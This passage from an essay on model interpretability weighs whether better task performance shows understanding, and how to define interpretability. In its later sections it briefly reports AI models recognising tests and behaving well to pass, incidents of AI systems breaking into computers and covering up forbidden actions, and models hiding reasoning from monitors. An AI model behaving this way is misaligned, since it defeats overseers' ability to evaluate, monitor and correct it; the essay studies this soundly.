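Nobody knows the values of these numbers for any explanation. Measuring them would require an independent way to identify the people who understand, and if researchers had one, they wouldn't need to use performance gains. They can estimate some of the numbers indirectly. For instance, the gain from random heatmaps suggests that improvement without understanding is common in the hotel review task, though an average can't show how many individuals improved.

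The values also depend on what understanding means. If it requires people to be able to explain something in their own words, as Hills holds, nobody who understands will fail a fair test of explaining, so a failure reduces the chance that the person understands to zero. If someone can understand an orrery without being able to explain it in words, we should expect some people who understand it to fail, so the chance stays above zero.

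### Why someone might have no answer

A doctor who improves but can't explain the model's outputs may not understand them. She may also understand them in a way that she can't put into words, or have received the wrong question, or have forgotten, or lack a word for what she sees. Researchers can look for different signs of each:

| Possible reason for the silence | Observation that would support it |
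|---|---|
| No understanding | She also fails when she can answer by pointing or predicting, and does badly on unfamiliar cases |
| Tacit understanding | She predicts correctly how changes to unfamiliar X-rays will affect the output, but can't describe a rule even with help |
| A badly chosen question | She answers well once the researcher asks about what she actually uses |
| Forgetting | She could answer during the training but can't answer later, and a reminder brings the answer back |
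| Missing vocabulary | She reliably picks out new examples, and can state the rule once somebody gives her a word for them |

Tacit understanding and no understanding are the hardest to tell apart, because both are compatible with excellent scores on familiar cases. A person with a good memory and no understanding will do well until the cases change, and so will a person who has learned a wrong rule that usually gives the right answer.

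In principle, researchers can easily test for forgetting by questioning some people during the training and everyone at the end. But early questions can draw people's attention to things they would otherwise have missed, as they did in the experiment with pairs of pictures. So if the people questioned early do better at the end, that doesn't show that the others forgot. It would be more convincing if the same people could answer early on but not later.

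A researcher who hasn't decided what the answer should be about can choose a bad question. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes this point about language models that explain people's choices. It distinguishes, among other things, the rule a person follows, the information they use and the process they go through. Our doctor might know that she uses what she sees at the bottom of the left lung, but be unable to say what rule she applies to it. If the researcher asks only for the rule, the doctor will appear to know nothing.

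An idea like AlphaZero's may not have a name, so missing vocabulary is the most likely of these problems. The researcher could invent a name, but would need to illustrate it with examples, and those might teach the idea to someone who didn't already have it. So it's important to check whether the person can pick out new cases before showing them the examples.

### Why an account can't replace performance

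People can improve without understanding, but what they say isn't a reliable measure of understanding either, because people can invent reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers seem to have done this when they explained their choice of stockings. In the hypothetical example, six of the thirty doctors who gave a satisfactory explanation didn't understand the model.

A researcher can check an account by finding cases where it and its rivals predict different behaviour, which *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* also recommends. Suppose the doctor says that the model responds to a shadow at the bottom of the lung, and that she uses this to predict its outputs. The researcher suspects that she just predicts "pneumonia" whenever the map has a large red area. The two rules agree on most X-rays, so her score can't show which one she uses. The researcher should test her on X-rays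 with the shadow but little red, and on others with a lot of red but no shadow. If her predictions follow the red, her account of her method is wrong, even if it is sincere.

Her account of the model might still be right, because she could have read it in the software manual. The researcher can check the account separately by running the model on altered X-rays.

### Tests between performing and explaining

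Several tests demand more than a good score but don't require people to state a rule. One is to change the goal, so that memorised responses no longer work. A sugar factory player who has learned to respond to an output of 6 with a workforce of 7 will do well while the target is 9. If the target changes to 4, the same response gives an output of 8, whereas a player who knows the equation will choose a workforce of 5 and hit the new target.

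*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives a reason for testing people on more than one goal. Somebody who asks why something happened may face any of several decisions, and the speaker often can't tell which. The account therefore considers a set of possible decisions and weights each by how likely the listener is to face it. The doctor might have to decide whether the model is safe to use with another hospital's X-rays. But people who rely on a rule of thumb will still pass if it happens to suit both goals, and people who understand the explanation will fail if they lack another skill the new task requires.

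Researchers can also ask people to predict what will happen if the input changes, which is close to Grimm's idea of grasping an explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, recommends that researchers test their own hypotheses this way, for example by looking for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, add that a claim about part of a network should be specific. If that part controls the tone of a review, altering it should change the tone but not the facts.

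A researcher could ask the doctor for equally specific predictions. If she understands that the model relies on the metal marker, she should expect the output to change when somebody erases the marker, but not when they erase a similar speck elsewhere. Knowing about pneumonia won't help her make either prediction, so the test rules out people who have learned only about the disease. But people can still pass by memorising a list of effects, or by working out the answers from an explanation still on the screen.

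People can't pass by copying every output if they are asked to spot the model's errors, which Chen, Feng and colleagues treat as a separate kind of understanding. Orgad and colleagues likewise include trusting or overriding an output among the actions that an explanation should help users take. Someone who rejects every output will catch every error, so the researcher must also count how many correct outputs people reject. Even then, a lung specialist who ignores the maps may do very well. Someone who understands the model thoroughly can also fail the test if they don't know enough medicine to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

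Colin, Arora, Shymanski and their colleagues withdrew the explanations before the test. This rules out copying from the screen, but participants may still improve because they picked up a new habit or learned a fact about the subject. Withdrawing the explanations can also be too strict a test, since a driver who gets lost without a road map may still understand the map. If a hospital always displays saliency maps, patients have more reason to care how doctors perform with the maps than without them.

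Teaching somebody else is a harder test than performing well, but a teacher doesn't need to state a rule, because they can point, demonstrate and choose examples. If the pupil does equally well, as in the test that Shanks and St. John proposed, the teacher's knowledge wasn't purely private. Researchers need to compare the pupil with people who received no instruction, because practice alone might explain the improvement. A teaching test also misses people who understand something but teach it badly, and it can't distinguish understanding from a good rule of thumb. For example, Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet taught novices to sex photographs of chicks without telling them why the beads differ between the sexes.

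Orgad and colleagues cite the AlphaZero study as an example of interpretability research with well-validated results, because the grandmasters learned from the machine. Calling the results well validated seems generous for such a small study with no control group.

These tests have different weaknesses, so passing several is stronger evidence of understanding than passing one. Suppose that, among the doctors who improved but couldn't explain the model, those who understand are three times as likely as the others to predict the effects of altered X-rays. If a doctor's chance of understanding had fallen to 29%, passing this test would bring it back to 55%, even if she never explained the model in words.

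### When results are enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often does without explanations and should sometimes continue to do so. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much tissue as possible, because they believed it made breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

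London concludes that hospitals should rely on careful tests of a model's accuracy and use each model only for the tasks on which it has passed them. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models, without assurance of some benefit that offsets their lower accuracy, "simply a lethal prejudice" (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, 2023). London even defends the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The rating was correct given the care that hospitals were already providing, but it would be a mistake to use it for a different decision, such as which patients can do without intensive care.

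The argument is about models, but it extends to people who use explanations. If trials showed that patients did better when doctors used saliency maps, a hospital would have good reason to use the maps even if no doctor could say how they helped. More patients would die if the hospital waited until doctors could. But this doesn't support premise 2, because London argues that people can sometimes do without understanding, not that good results prove they have it.

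Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to healthier patients. Doctors have to interpret its outputs, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even minor mistakes, particularly if they find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand might therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues add that in many cases there may be no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that simpler models can often match neural networks on medical data.

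These are strong objections to choosing a model by its accuracy alone. But the point about doctors' reactions still appeals to performance, in this case the performance of doctors and models together, measured by patient outcomes. A trial could compare the two models without asking any doctor for reasons. Hatherley and colleagues don't reject black boxes altogether. Neither does a 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

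A good record, though, covers only the conditions it comes from, and the hospital's model would fail if the technicians stopped using the metal marker. London recommends testing models on data from several places and continuing to check them in use. This would probably reveal the failure, but only after it had affected some patients. A doctor who could say that the model relied on the marker could have warned the technicians beforehand.

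### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

Since 2025, several researchers have called for judging interpretability by its uses. Orgad and colleagues want research on AI models to produce insights that lead people to do something they otherwise wouldn't, such as removing bad training data or overriding a wrong diagnosis. They ask how concretely researchers specify that action and how well they have tested it. They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as changing the prompt, because comparing the methods only with one another is "grading on a curve".

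Orgad and colleagues don't need premise 2, because they treat improvement on a task and understandability as separate criteria and don't have to infer one from the other. An explanation could meet one and not the other. If doctors improve with maps that baffle them, the maps are useful but hard to understand.

Google DeepMind's team gives an example of acting on very incomplete understanding. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. Their rough idea of what was happening inside the model was enough to show that the 0% result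 was falsely reassuring.

The team also warns that people can improve on a test without improving at what it is supposed to measure. A lie detector that looks for explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", might score very well on a benchmark but miss careful liars. Performance gains have the same weakness as a measure of understanding. If developers choose explanations by how much they raise users' scores, they may end up with explanations that give away the answer.

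Some critics go further. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers measure both understanding and practical results, the practical measure comes to dominate, and only work that beat the alternatives survives. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends research without an immediate use because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and say they don't want all research to be immediately useful.

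The critics are right that a test of usefulness can overlook understanding whose use comes later, but people who aim at understanding without such a test can fool themselves. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on a method for splitting a network's activity into readable parts, and judged it by how accurately the parts could reconstruct the activity. The researchers say they learned far more once they tried the method on practical tasks, where it often did worse than simpler methods.

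### Where people need stated reasons

Some tasks require people to state what they have found. Google DeepMind's team describes an exercise in which some researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. Those investigating succeed only if they can say what the goal is. Their answer is also easy to check, because those who trained the model know the goal.

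Other audits require only a verdict. Guo and colleagues simulated one in which the auditor had to judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments. A language model playing the auditor became 4 percentage points more accurate when it saw the five most important features of the audited model's internal activity. A human auditor could make the same gain without being able to explain the basis for their judgment. That would be useful as a warning, but the developers would still have to find out what to fix. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that incidents in which AI systems broke into real computer systems, or tried to cover up forbidden actions, have increased the need to find root causes and explain them clearly to the public. An investigator who was excellent at spotting misbehaving models but couldn't say what was wrong with them couldn't provide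 that explanation.

Contesting a decision also requires reasons. A rejected loan applicant may learn from a counterfactual explanation that they need to earn more, and we can judge that advice by whether they later get a loan. But an applicant who thinks the rejection was unfair wants to show that it was wrong, not just get approved next time. They need to challenge the justification for the decision, which Hatherley and colleagues distinguish from an explanation of why it came about. European Union law restricts automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention. If the person who intervenes can reliably sense bad rejections but can't give reasons, they can reverse some of them, but the applicants they turn down will have no reasons to challenge on appeal.

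In science, performance is enough for some purposes but not others. A chemist might study a model's heatmaps and become much better at picking molecules that kill bacteria, without being able to say what she looks for. Her laboratory could test each molecule and perhaps develop a drug from one, just as doctors used aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked. But until somebody stated her idea, her colleagues would have to ask her to choose molecules for them, and they couldn't check the idea or apply it to another disease. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues for trying to understand neural networks fully, even when less ambitious methods pay off sooner, because knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on.

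## Whether interpretability needs a single definition

The chemist's colleagues need her reasons, even though her results are enough for her laboratory. Tjoa and Guan thought that such differences between tasks might make a single definition of interpretability unnecessary. According to premise 3, interpretability consists in being understood in the way that a better score reveals. If Tjoa and Guan are right, this premise is doubtful, because a score on one task can hardly define interpretability for every task.

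It isn't obvious what a unified version of interpretability would be. Researchers might want one measure, so that they could place every model on the same scale. They might want one definition that fits the word wherever people use it. Or they might hope to find one underlying property that all interpretable models share.

### What follows from having many tests

Doctors check blood pressure, eyesight and blood counts, but they have no test for health itself. An average of all the results would be little use to somebody with a broken leg. Yet the doctors are arguably all interested in the same thing, whether the body works as it should. Philosophers argue about that definition of health, but the fact that an eye chart can't detect anaemia would be a poor reason to reject it.

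A single definition doesn't guarantee a single property either. We can define a poison, roughly, as a substance that does serious harm when a small amount gets into the body. But poisons needn't share any chemical property. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, while arsenic and snake venom do harm in other ways.

If different tasks need different kinds of interpretability, it follows at most that one measure isn't enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered one definition of interpretability and three ways of evaluating it, which is consistent.

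Premise 3 also has a problem, because it turns a measure into a definition. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, people who had trained with highlights and a list of typical words became much better at reversing BERT's output, but no better at guessing it. If interpretability is the performance gain, the training materials made BERT more interpretable to people when they were editing reviews, but not when the same people were guessing its output. Each task would then have its own kind of interpretability. Tjoa and Guan present the lack of a unified version as an afterthought to their proposal, but it follows from the proposal taken literally. A defender could say instead that a gain measures how interpretable a model is *for a given task*. That is more reasonable, but it makes the gain a measure again, and somebody still has to say what it measures.

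### Lipton's case against one concept

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton made the best-known case against a single definition in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). (The orrery example came from the philosopher Peter Lipton.) Zachary Lipton noticed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined. After examining the literature, Lipton concluded that it was ill-defined and that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept".

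Some of the ideas Lipton found concern transparency, or how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, which requires more than predicting its output. It is decomposable if each input and parameter means something by itself. It is algorithmically transparent if researchers understand its training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it always reaches the same solution. Other ideas concern post-hoc explanations, such as captions, saliency maps and comparisons with similar examples, which can be informative without showing how the model works.

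Even a linear model, which many people consider interpretable by nature, can meet one definition of interpretability but not another. A linear model with 50,000 inputs requires 50,000 multiplications, far too many to do by hand, while a tiny neural network with two inputs and one layer of three units requires only nine. The weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

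Lipton compares linear models with deep networks on each notion. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that engineers have heavily processed, and the comparison then comes out like this:

| What someone might mean by "interpretable" | Linear model with many engineered inputs | Deep network with nearly raw inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A person can work through the whole calculation | No | No |
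| The inputs mean something by themselves | Often not | Usually |
| Researchers can prove that training reaches one solution | Yes | No |
| It has learned patterns that people can visualise or put into words | Less so | More so |

The question of which model is more interpretable has no answer without further details, so Lipton asks researchers to settle on a specific definition whenever they claim that a model is interpretable.

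That is good advice, but the table alone doesn't show that there are several concepts. We also can't say whether somebody with poor eyesight is healthier than somebody with high blood pressure, yet we don't conclude that "health" is ambiguous. A single concept can have several dimensions, and then some comparisons have no answer.

Lipton points out that we often call human decisions interpretable because people can explain them, even though human brains have none of the three kinds of transparency. The process by which people decide may be separate from the process by which they explain. So a person can be clearly interpretable in one sense and clearly a black box in another. These two senses seem less likely to be dimensions of one thing than eyesight and blood pressure, which may both be dimensions of health.

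Lipton does find that the ideas share a motive: people ask for interpretability when the formal goal of training doesn't match what they care about in practice, for example when a hiring model should be lawful and ethical as well as accurate. But things wanted for the same reason may have little else in common, as with smoke alarms and seat belts. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) reads Lipton as treating interpretability as something people construct for their own purposes, rather than a view of a reality independent of them. On that reading, Lipton would reject a single underlying property but could accept a definition based on purpose.

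The disagreement over terms has persisted. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that witnesses to a House of Lords review of AI in 2017 used the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a recent survey, finds that the field still has no formal definition of interpretability. This shows how people use the words, but it is weaker evidence of whether there is a single concept to define, because common usage can misclassify things, as it did when people called whales fish.

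### Krishnan's case for doing without it

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and questions whether the "black box problem" is as important as most people assume. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as having few inputs, correctly formalizes it.

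One difficulty is that people may want to understand different things. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's point that the causal process inside a network doesn't neatly correspond to a justification. Similarly, a person who explains an answer by describing their neurons firing has told you what caused it but not their reasons for giving it.

Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and can often get that in another way. Suppose a bank worries that its model treats women unfairly. It could compare the model's decisions for men and women with similar finances, and correct any difference, without anyone understanding the model. Krishnan thinks that people who call the problem a lack of interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem,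 and then overlook the others.

The argument about meaning seems too strong. If people needed an adequate account of a concept before they could assess a definition of it, nobody could ever have defined anything for the first time. People judge a proposed definition by whether it fits cases they roughly agree on. Even without a theory, most would reject a definition under which a network with a billion parameters was easier to understand than a rule with three conditions.

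The argument about ends is better, but it works only for people who know their ends and can test for them. The bank can check for a difference between men and women because it has thought of that possibility. The hospital had no reason to run a test without the metal marker until somebody understood that the model relied on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted interpretability for such situations, in which people can't list everything that might go wrong. Krishnan's conclusion is also more modest than the title suggests. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan as saying that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

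### Interpretable to whom, and for what

One response to this variety is to define interpretability relative to a person and a purpose, so that researchers would ask whether a model is interpretable to a certain person for a certain purpose. The philosopher Carlos Zednik has proposed a framework in which the people involved with a system need different kinds of knowledge about it. In the hospital, an engineer might have to know which part of the model to repair, while a patient might only want to know what affected one diagnosis. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes types of interpretability by which parts of machine learning we want to explain and which parts we use to explain them. For example, one person might use the input to explain an output, and another might use the training data to explain the trained model.

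Accounts like these make interpretability relative, which does not commit us to the pluralist view that there are several kinds of interpretability and no need to unify them. Chocolate can poison a dog in an amount that would be harmless to a person, and we don't need a separate definition of "poison" for dogs. In the same way, a model can be interpretable to the engineer and not to the patient in a single sense of the word. If interpretability is one relation between a model, a person and a purpose, we should expect the differences between tasks that Tjoa and Guan noticed.

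A relative definition can be too broad, though. "Good for somebody's purpose" covers both bread knives and lullabies, which have too little in common to be worth studying together. A useful definition needs a relation that is the same in each case, and the obvious candidate is understanding. But asking whether the engineer and the patient understand in the same sense reopens the dispute among philosophers. Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, accordingly treats what interpretability is as a question that leads into philosophy.

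### A general account of interpretation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, try to supply one definition. They think that much of the confusion comes from using "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as if they meant the same thing. In their view, neural networks are already explainable. On one long-standing account in the philosophy of science, a person explains an event by deducing it from general laws and the facts of the case. You can do this for a network by stating the function it calculates and the input it received. The deduction may be enormous, and its complexity makes it harder to understand, but it is still an explanation.

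Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as changing an explanation to produce a more understandable one. Suppose the explanation of a breast-scan model is that the variable *v* affects its output. Someone looks up how engineers set up the model, finds that *v* stands for tissue that shows up white, and replaces *v* with those words. A radiologist can follow the new explanation.

Another technique is to explain less. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, then

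$$h(x) = |x|.$$

Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace the original function with $f(x) = x$, which is simpler and correct for those inputs. Explanations of a single output simplify in a similar way. One can also replace the network with a model that approximates it, such as a decision tree. A tree can imitate a network as closely as you like, but a tree that closely imitates a useful network tends to be very large, so making it more accurate makes it less helpful for understanding the network.

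This is progress towards unity, because it treats saliency maps, simplified models and plain-language labels as ways of doing the same thing. It also gives Erasmus and colleagues an answer to Krishnan. They find it compelling that opacity has other solutions, but say this is no reason to give up on defining interpretability.

Their definition, however, relies on one explanation being more understandable than another without saying how to measure this, which is the hardest part. They accept that understandability depends partly on the user's psychology, and they say that nobody can assess whether an interpretation has succeeded until somebody chooses which features of an explanation provide understanding. A pluralist could accept this definition in full and still say that different users need different measures of "more understandable".

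### Formal definitions and flattering tests

Some computer scientists have filled the gap by stipulation. LIME, a popular method for explaining single outputs, looks for a simple model that behaves like the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a given input. Let $f$ be the complicated model, $x$ the input and $G$ a set of simple models. LIME chooses

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

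Here $L$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, $\pi_x$ determines what counts as near, and $\Omega$ measures how complex $g$ is, for example by counting the inputs it uses. Tjoa and Guan describe minimising $\Omega$ as maximising interpretability.

Comparisons then become easy, since an explanation with three inputs counts as better than one with ten. But people don't always understand simpler explanations better, so experiments have to test whether they do. Dinu and colleagues' participants sometimes did worse with a simple model's weights than with random bars. In Lipton's classification, $\Omega$ captures only something close to simulatability.

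The philosophers David Watson and Luciano Floridi propose a broader formal framework that scores an explanation on accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Simplicity means how understandable the explanation is to a given person, so the framework faces the same problem as the definition by Erasmus and colleagues. It also needs an agreed way to balance the scores. An accurate explanation that is hard to follow might score higher overall than a simple but rough one for an engineer, but lower for a patient.

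A different approach is to set requirements that any explanation must meet. Tjoa and Guan discuss one called implementation invariance: if two models give the same output for every possible input, an explanation should attribute the same importance to each part of the input in both. They think the requirement extends easily to other kinds of explanation, but it doesn't extend to explanations of how a model works. For example, one program might multiply small numbers by looking up the answer in a stored table, and another by repeated addition. Their outputs never differ, so explanations of what the outputs depend on should be the same, but correct explanations of how the programs work must be different.

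No explanation could satisfy both requirements. I think this is the best evidence for Lipton's position, since it doesn't depend on how people use words.

Someone who thinks that interpretability is one thing can reply that the two explanations have different subjects but that people can understand both in the same sense, just as they can understand both a country's laws and its weather.

Unifiers also worry that if every researcher may choose a definition, nobody can compare methods, and a developer can choose whichever test makes a product look good. For example, the developer of the highlights and word lists for BERT could report how often people reversed BERT's output and leave out how often they guessed it. Lipton adds that developers who optimise explanations to please people may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*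 (2017), Lipton complains that the only proof of interpretability is sometimes an appealing picture.

Tjoa and Guan see the danger too. They discuss an idea from Doshi-Velez and Kim, that the majority should agree on criteria for interpretability after many rounds of discovery, justification and rebuttal. This would stop people from quietly adjusting the criteria to suit themselves. But they warn that the process may never converge, and that it would be worse if two opposing factions formed, each with plenty of supporters. Elsewhere in the survey, they hope that mathematics might one day unite the different views in a coherent framework, so they don't seem to have settled on pluralism.

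A shared definition wouldn't do much to stop the developer, since guessing BERT's output and reversing it both fit the definition Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. It would help more if researchers agreed on a set of tests for each purpose and reported all the results. Medicine has no single measure of health, but it prevents some abuse in this way, by requiring drug companies to say before a trial what they will measure.

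### Performers and explainers

Two doctors might use the same saliency maps. One diagnoses better with them but can't explain the model's outputs, while the other explains the outputs correctly but diagnoses no better. A pluralist can say that the model is interpretable to both, in different ways. Someone who wants a single definition has to say that one of them lacks something interpretability requires.

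Unifiers disagree about which of the two lacks understanding. Anyone who accepts premise 3 will say the explainer, whose score hasn't improved. Erasmus and colleagues would say the performer, because in their view "you just cannot understand things you cannot explain". They base this on several accounts in which understanding something involves having an explanation of it. But having an explanation isn't the same as being able to state one. Strevens, whom they cite, allows for a person who grasps explanatory facts without forming sentences, as someone watching an orrery might. So their conclusion follows only if "can explain" includes pointing and demonstrating, in which case the performer may also understand.

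Tjoa and Guan define interpretability as the ability to provide an interpretation, which depends on whether somebody can produce a more understandable explanation. If an engineer could give the silent doctor an explanation that she would understand, we learn something from her present silence about the maps she has been using, but rather little about the model. Tjoa and Guan might not welcome this consequence of their definition.

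Krishnan would ask why we wanted the doctors to understand the model. The performer has achieved the aim if it was better diagnosis, but not if it was to justify decisions to patients. On this view, there is no further question about which doctor finds the model "really" interpretable.

The pluralist's answer is the most permissive, and risks counting too much as interpretability. Even random highlights helped people judge hotel reviews, so if every improvement reveals some kind of interpretability, random highlights make a model interpretable, which is absurd. A sensible pluralist will require every kind of interpretability to involve some information about the model, but this shared requirement is the beginning of a single definition.

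Much of this looks like a dispute about a word, since everyone can agree on what each doctor can do, but the word still matters when people act on it. A hospital that buys "interpretable" software may expect its doctors to be able to justify their decisions to patients, then find that the software only improves their scores. Lipton's advice to say which kind of interpretability one means would prevent that misunderstanding, whether or not a single definition covers every kind.

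### What evidence could decide

Scientists have sometimes discovered that one word covered two things. In the 18th century, the chemist Joseph Black noticed that melting ice keeps absorbing heat without getting warmer. This meant that heat and temperature, which people had tended to treat as the same, were different quantities. But measures can also disagree when there is only one thing to measure. Scientists did not conclude that there were two temperatures because mercury and alcohol thermometers give slightly different readings between the points at which they are set to agree. The readings differ because the liquids expand unevenly.

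The gap between performing and explaining could be like either case. Shanks and St. John suspected that badly chosen questions caused much of it, which would make it a measurement fault, as with the thermometer. If better questions consistently closed the gap, the unifier would have the stronger argument. If the gap remained and each ability predicted different things, the pluralist would. For example, performers might do better under time pressure, and explainers might adapt better to a new goal.

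Even then, predicting a model and describing it would be two abilities in people, and interpretability is supposed to be a property of models. A single property of a model could produce both abilities. The classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, for example, was probably easy to predict and to describe because it relied on one thing anyone can see.

A suggestion by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which Tjoa and Guan also discuss, could provide evidence about models and methods. Researchers would fill in a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and people's performance in the cells, and then look for a few hidden dimensions that account for the results. In the simplest case, the gain $g_{ij}$ on task $i$ with method $j$ would be

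$$g_{ij} = a_i\, b_j,$$

where $a_i$ depends only on the task and $b_j$ only on the method. Suppose three methods produce gains of 4, 8 and 12 points on one task and 2, 4 and 6 on another. A single number for each method (1, 2 and 3) then accounts for everything, and it would be natural to call that number interpretability. If the gains on the other task were 9, 3 and 6, no single number would work.

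A simple result would surprise most people who have read the experiments, because the same explanation often helps with one task and not another. It also wouldn't prove that the number measured understanding, since the best method might just be the one that revealed the most answers. Tjoa and Guan point out that the table would be gigantic, so for now there is far too little data to fill it.

Evidence of this sort helps show whether interpretability is one property, or at least whether it has one measure. It can't fully settle whether there should be one definition, because that is partly a decision about how to use the word. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what makes simple models interpretable, which is a more promising approach than arguing about neural networks. If people can't agree about simple models, they are unlikely to agree about harder cases.

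### Mechanistic interpretability and its changing aims

Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, only partly avoids the dispute. Researchers can check a claim about a mechanism without asking whether any audience finds it clear, because they know every number in the network, can repeat an experiment exactly, and can alter any part to see what happens. But nobody could use a correct account with a million parts, so researchers still have to consider what people can understand if they want to read their results.

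In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook define mechanistic interpretability by its aim of uncovering how a trained system is organised and how it works as a whole. They argue that safety requires this knowledge, that explaining a system piece by piece can't provide it, and that researchers should borrow coordinated strategies of discovery from the life sciences. Their definition is clearer than most, partly because it serves a particular purpose. It doesn't suit everyone, since a rejected loan applicant, for example, doesn't need to know how the bank's model works as a whole.

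Recent work has moved away from that aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work whose progress it could measure by experiment. A year later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, separated the question of whether neurons are interpretable from whether they are useful, which premise 3 would merge. A companion article had argued that individual neurons, the small calculating units of a network, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Shone and Dunlap then tested whether neurons were useful for safety work. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If usefulness were the measure of interpretability, this result would count against the companion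 article's claim. Shone and Dunlap treat it as a separate finding, which seems reasonable.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. According to Lindsey, the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

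One reason Lindsey gives is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of its problems, which makes it more urgent to look inside the model.

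The change shows that researchers can do useful work without agreeing on a definition of interpretability, as long as they know what each tool is for. Lindsey's team needs one test for a monitor that should catch bad behaviour as it happens, and another for a tool that should explain the causes. The change doesn't show that full understanding was the wrong definition, since a team can postpone a difficult goal without changing its mind about what the goal is.
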